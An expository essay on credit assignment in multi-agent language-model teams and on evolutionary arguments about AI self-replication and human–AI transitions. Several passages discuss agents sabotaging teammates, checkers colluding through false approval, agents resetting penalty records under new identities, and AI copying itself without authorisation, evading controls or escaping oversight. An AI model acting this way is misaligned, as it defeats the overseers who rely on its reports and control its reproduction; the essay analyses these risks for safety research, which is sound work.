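Developers often build AI systems as teams of agents, most of them language models that pass text to one another. Unlike the parts of a single network, agents can have separate fates. A developer can copy an agent that does well, replace one that does badly, or train each on its own score. An agent may then gain in ways that harm its teammates, so selection within the group is possible.

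### Three ways to reward a team member

Individual reward scores each agent on its own work, while shared reward gives every agent the whole team's score. Difference reward gives each agent the team's score minus what the team would have scored without that agent. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, who developed the idea in the late 1990s, called one version "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

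*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes two properties of a good reward. It should be factored, meaning that whenever an agent raises its own reward, the whole system benefits. It should also be learnable, meaning that it depends mainly on that agent's own actions. Individual reward is usually learnable but may not be factored. Shared reward is factored, but in a large team it depends mostly on what the other agents do.

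Difference rewards have the form *U* = *G* − *D*, where *G* is the team's score and *D* is a quantity that the agent can't affect. An agent that raises *G* by two therefore raises *U* by two. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* notes that every reward of this form is factored, meaning that an agent's action raises its own reward exactly when it raises the team's score. According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, one such reward, wonderful life utility, is also usually far easier to learn from than a shared reward.

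Suppose three agents, A, B and C, share a fixed amount of computer time to fix bugs in a program, and the team's score is the number of bugs fixed. A and B each fix six, and C does nothing. A could take most of B's computer time and fix eight, but B would then fix only two.

| Reward | A's behaviour | A earns | B earns | C earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Cooperates | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Individual | Takes B's time | 8 | 2 | 0 |
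| Shared | Cooperates | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Shared | Takes B's time | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Difference | Cooperates | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Difference | Takes B's time | 4 | 2 | 0 |

For the last two rows, B would fix six bugs without A. Without B, A would fix six if it kept to its own share of the time and eight if it also took B's share. C's absence would change nothing.

Individual reward favours sabotage, even though sabotage lowers the team's total by two bugs. The other two rewards make sabotage unprofitable, but shared reward gives the idle agent as much as the agents that did all the work.

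Shared reward still gives C a reason to work, because its work would raise the team's score, but C may not learn this. Suppose A and B happen to fix 16 bugs in a run where C idles, and only nine in a run where C fixes three. C's shared reward is 16 for idling and 12 for working, but its difference reward is 0 for idling and 3 for working.

Difference reward prevents sabotage only if the developer trains each agent to raise its own reward. If the developer instead copies the highest-scoring agent and discards the others, sabotage can spread. When A sabotages B, A's difference reward falls from 6 to 4, but B's falls from 6 to 2, so the developer copies A. Shared reward avoids this because team-mates always score the same, so selection acts only between teams.

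Difference reward also undervalues backup. If A and B both find the same bug, neither earns credit for it, because the team would still have found it if one of them had been absent. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over all the smaller teams it could have joined. But the number of possible teams grows quickly, from eight with three agents to 1,024 with ten (counting the empty team).

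### Experiments with language models

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared shared and difference reward in pairs of agents that solve mathematics problems. The Thinker writes out some reasoning, and the Solver reads it and gives the answer. To find the Thinker's contribution, the researchers had the Solver answer the same problem without the reasoning. If the Solver did equally well both times, the Thinker's contribution was zero. Removing the Solver would have left no answer to score, so they based its reward on both the team's result and the Solver's result when it worked alone.

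| Model used for both agents | MATH500, shared reward | MATH500, difference reward | AMC23, shared reward | AMC23, difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% | 25.0% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% | 42.5% | 52.5% |

Difference reward did better on MATH500 with all four models, but by only 5 to 11 problems out of 500, and any one of these gains could be due to chance. AMC23 has just 40 problems, so its results vary more. With a different training algorithm, Olmo 3 7B scored 84.4% on MATH500 with difference reward and 87.0% with shared reward. The comparison also did not account for the extra computation that difference reward required.

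Shared reward did better than difference reward in a team of four agents trained to report on chest X-rays (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026, *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation*). One agent examined the left of the image, one the right and one the centre, and the fourth combined their findings. The team scored 0.556 with shared reward and 0.518 with difference reward on a measure of how accurately the reports identified common conditions, where 1 is perfect.

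Baba and colleagues suggest that removing an agent gave a misleading measure of its value. When another agent was removed, the fourth agent had to write a report from incomplete findings, which it never did in normal use. The difference in score therefore depended partly on how well the fourth agent coped without the missing findings.

Replacing a message instead of deleting it avoids this problem. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an agent produces several alternative messages, and the rest of the team finishes the task with each one. A message's credit is its average result minus the average for the alternatives. The paper shows that deletion shifts the credit for all of an agent's possible messages by the same amount. Deletion therefore ranks a single agent's messages correctly, but it can mislead a developer who compares agents.

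In five training runs with a two-agent team, this method scored 8.28 percentage points higher on MATH500 than MAGRPO, which uses a shared score. The method requires a complete record of everything that affects the later agents, because hidden memory could make a re-run misleading. It also needs more re-runs as teams grow. If a developer is limited to eight re-runs per problem and the team sends five messages, each message gets fewer than two re-runs on average, which is too few to compare alternatives.

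These experiments provide little evidence about sabotage. Training compared each agent's attempts with its own other attempts at the same problem, so an agent gained nothing by making a team-mate look worse.

### When every agent is a copy of one model

If all the agents in a team use the same parameters, and the developer keeps or discards the model as a whole, no agent can spread its own parameters in place of the others'. Such a team resembles the cloned cells of a body, or the cloned teams of simulated robots that evolved altruism.

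Copies of one model can still have conflicting aims. Suppose a company uses one copy to buy parts for one division and another copy to sell those parts for a second division, and tells each to get the best price for its division. The copies will push the price in opposite directions because their instructions differ.

Such differences can also become heritable. Many agents keep written memories of earlier tasks. If a developer gives new agents the memories of the most successful old ones, those memories meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they vary, affect success and pass to successors, even though the agents' parameters never change. Two agents can have identical parameters but differ in the memory that causes a behaviour, just as two cells of one body can differ only at a new mutation.

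Identical agents don't automatically work well together. Baba and colleagues first tested their X-ray team with four untrained copies of the medical model MedGemma. The team scored 0.309 for identifying common conditions, while one copy working alone scored 0.523. This was a failure of coordination, since none of the copies had anything to gain from a bad report.

Training then adjusted each copy's parameters separately, and the copies became specialists. On a different measure of accuracy, the left-side agent scored 0.214 for findings on the left and 0.011 for findings on the right. The right-side agent scored 0.257 for findings on the right and 0.001 for findings on the left. Their parameters now differed, but shared reward still gave them a common interest in the final report.

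### Can agents police one another?

Agents can check one another's work, much as honeybee workers remove one another's eggs. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, while a wrong answer or a detected cheat earns 0. If honest work succeeds with probability *h* and the checker catches a fraction *p* of cheats, cheating pays when

1 − *p* > *h*.

If honest agents solve a task 90% of the time, catching slightly more than 10% of cheats makes cheating less rewarding than honest work. If they solve it 20% of the time, the checker has to catch more than 80%. Checking therefore has to be strictest on hard tasks, where mistakes and cheats are probably hardest to detect. An extra penalty for detected cheats would lower these thresholds.

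Kinship gives honeybee workers a reason to police one another, but a checking agent's incentives depend on how the developer rewards it. A checker rewarded for each fault it reports can gain by reporting faults that don't exist, while one that shares in the reward for every answer that passes can gain by approving bad work. In the second case, the worker agent and the checker both benefit from a false approval, so they can collude without a secret agreement. Even an honest checker may miss faults if it is a copy of the worker agent and has the same weaknesses.

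In a second method, Li and colleagues limit the effect of dishonest checking. Each agent scores itself and its partner, but an outside program marks the final answer as right (+1) or wrong (−1). The agents' scores can change this reward by at most 0.2, so a wrong answer never earns more than −0.8. If both agents give each other top marks, the effect cancels out because only each agent's share of the total matters. An agent could still gain by overrating itself when it expects the answer to be right.

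On MATH500, peer scoring beat shared reward by 1.4 points in one test and 0.2 in another, and tied with it in a third. The tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether agents would catch a partner that cheated.

Escalating penalties work on AI agents only if the record of past offenses follows the agent, or the model it runs on. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) models two agents that repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each can spend a year less in jail by betraying the other. Each betrayal also adds a fixed amount to the penalty for future ones. If that amount is 0.4 years, the penalty after three betrayals is 1.2 years, which is more than the year another betrayal would save. But an AI agent, unlike an insect, can be restarted under a new identity, which resets its count to zero.

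Developers could also restrict what each agent can do. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, 2024) observes that parts have repeatedly become simpler after major evolutionary transitions, while the whole came to shape their incentives and information. The paper calls intelligence in the parts "a two-edged sword", because intelligent parts may be more useful but simple ones are easier to control. A team of narrow agents under one controller would have fewer ways to cheat, but it would depend heavily on the controller.

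### AI that could evolve without a breeder

So far, a developer has decided which agents to copy. In *Evolvable AI* (PNAS, April 2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry warn that control would be harder if AI systems copied themselves. The abstract distinguishes a "breeder" scenario, in which humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AI systems spread in open environments and selection favours whichever spread best. Experiments with digital organisms suggest that cheating, parasitism and deception would follow, since these evolve even in very simple systems.

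According to HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an evolving AI would not need human-level intelligence to be dangerous, as the rabies virus can manipulate mammals without any intelligence. Imperfect controls on copying would also select for systems that evade them, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a control stops every copy except one, which has a heritable way around it. If that copy's descendants double in number every day, there will be more than a million after 20 days.

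Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider breeding AI risky too. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect human control over their reproduction, but developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it deceive people and escape control. AI could also evolve faster than organisms, because it can pass on what it has learned and improve its own design. Müller and colleagues therefore want reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control.

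They describe the possible result as a new major transition, in which AI replaces or dominates humans. This use of the term is looser than usual, because an AI system that began to copy itself outside its developer's control would gain independence, more like a transmissible cancer than a cell joining a body. A transition in the stricter sense would also require that such systems come to reproduce only as parts of something larger.

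The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in PNAS in July 2026 that current AI is domesticated, not feral. According to a Human Progress article, domestication depends on who controls reproduction. By this standard, dogs whose breeders choose their mates are domesticated, while house cats are only partly domesticated. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry therefore treats the breeder scenario as domestication and the ecosystem scenario as going feral.

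Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that deception in biology serves the deceiver's survival or reproduction. Misleading wing markings help a moth leave more offspring, but a deployed language model does not spread by deceiving its users. In Boudry's view, such a model only appears to deceive, because it has no interests of its own.

This is a good reason to doubt that current models have evolved a drive to reproduce. It is a weaker reason to dismiss deception, because training can make deceptive answers more common if a grader rewards them. Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying.

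Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that breeders of complex AI will be able to judge it only by its behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Being 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million requires about three million independent trials without a failure. Boudry replies that dog breeders also selected for visible traits without understanding genetics. But a badly behaved dog can do only limited damage, so the precedent offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

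Müller and colleagues also cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in host computers. They accept that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. For that to happen, the copies would also have to differ in heritable ways that affected how well they spread.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose testing for these conditions directly. They would assess whether a system can:

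- create new copies or instances of itself
- preserve its prompts, memories, tools or code in later versions
- change these, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning them
- undergo selection through rewards, market success or the evasion of controls
- act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud computers, robots or other means.

They also want developers to record the ancestry of prompts, memories and model variants. Such records would show whether a system was becoming a lineage, even if its underlying model stayed the same.

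The two sides disagree about how much caution is reasonable. Müller and colleagues want policy to address the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, citing opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of fossil fuels. But Boudry supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI agents. The two sides disagree mainly about how close current systems are to uncontrolled evolution.

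### Could humans and AI become one evolving unit?

Paul Rainey considers whether people and AI could together form a new kind of individual. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, he describes three routes:

| Route | What reproduces | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting AI systems change which people or groups succeed | Humans only | Reproduction of the human–AI pair |
| AI lineages reproduce independently and form partnerships with humans | Humans and AI separately | A stable partnership with aligned interests |
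| Children receive AI systems derived from their parents' systems | The human–AI pair | A reliable rule of inheritance |

On the second route, the partners would begin with separate interests, like the two microbes that formed the complex cell. Rainey expects they would need policing, sanctions or a choice of partner to stay aligned. The third route doesn't require changes to human DNA. If law or custom gave every child an AI system that had learned from the child's parents, families could differ in their genes and their AI, and selection could act on the combination.

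Inheritance on the third route would have to survive frequent changes in technology. People might replace the system they inherited many times before having children of their own. Unless each replacement preserved what their parents had passed on, the grandchildren's systems would be no more like their grandparents' systems than like anyone else's.

Companies might provide another route. They vary and compete, but they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey suggests that AI could store a company's routines and knowledge in a form that someone could copy to a new site, where the copy would recruit and train new staff. Competition might then favour companies that produced the most successful copies, and those companies might keep the employees who complied best with the AI.

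Rainey warns that humans could end up like mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but largely controlled by its nucleus. Those who start a transition may not control its result. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, 2025) reports early signs that people depend on AI, including its influence on their choice of partner and career, but calls the larger idea speculative.

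*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, a 2025 paper about human societies, objects to this kind of extension because social groups typically do not reproduce autonomously. It argues that relaxing this requirement would make the theory incoherent. The objection would still apply to a society that depended on AI, because a society can become highly integrated without producing daughter societies.

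Rainey accepts much of this, since he says the first route falls short of a full transition. The objection is weaker against the other two routes, which would create the missing reproduction. For companies, the test would be whether new ones inherited their traits mainly from one parent company. If they copied the best practices of many firms, selection would have no clear lines of descent to act on.

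### A Price equation for firms

Harré applies multilevel selection to firms as they are now, whether or not they reproduce. Harré defines fitness as growth in influence, such as promotion for a person or wider use for an AI agent. Harré's version of the Price equation attributes the change in average performance to selection between groups, among the people in each group and among the AI agents in each group. It also includes two cross terms, which measure whether successful people work with high-performing agents and whether successful agents work with high-performing people.

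The cross terms could show how a firm allocates its best tools, but adding them to the total makes it incorrect. Suppose a firm has two people and two AI agents, and measures fitness by how much each one's workload grows.

| Member | Works with | Workload before | Workload after | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Agent 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Person 2 | Agent 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent 1 | Person 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
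| Agent 2 | Person 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Average performance, weighted by workload, is 4/4 = 1 before the change and 8/8 = 1 after it. The people perform equally well and the agents' workloads grow equally, so there is no selection on performance among the people or among the agents. But the person whose workload grew most works with the better agent, so the first cross term is +1. Harré's equation divides this by the mean fitness of 2 and gives a rise of 0.5 in average performance, although the average did not change.

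The equation also leaves out some changes in average performance. If AI agents perform better than people and take over some of their work, average performance rises even without selection among the people or among the agents. Members can also improve through learning while their workloads stay the same. The ordinary Price equation includes this improvement in its second term, which Harré's version omits. Developers can update AI agents quickly, so such improvement could be the largest source of change.

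To apply a corrected equation, researchers would need to measure fitness in the same unit for people and AI agents. Harré suggests promotion rates for people and computing resources for agents, which are not comparable. A share of the firm's work might serve for both. Researchers would also need a common scale of performance and records of each member at two dates. To find out whether working with a good agent helps a person succeed, they would need to know who worked with whom, and could then use a regression like those in contextual analysis. Harré lists measurement with real data as an open question. The paper's case studies, which include trading firms and Maine lobster fisheries, illustrate rules for cooperation but do not calculate the equation's terms.

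Researchers would also have to decide what counts as an AI agent's successor. Suppose a firm replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the agent's instructions and memories. The new version could count as the same agent after learning, or as a rival that displaced it. Average performance changes by the same amount either way, but in the equation the change counts as learning in the first case and as selection in the second.
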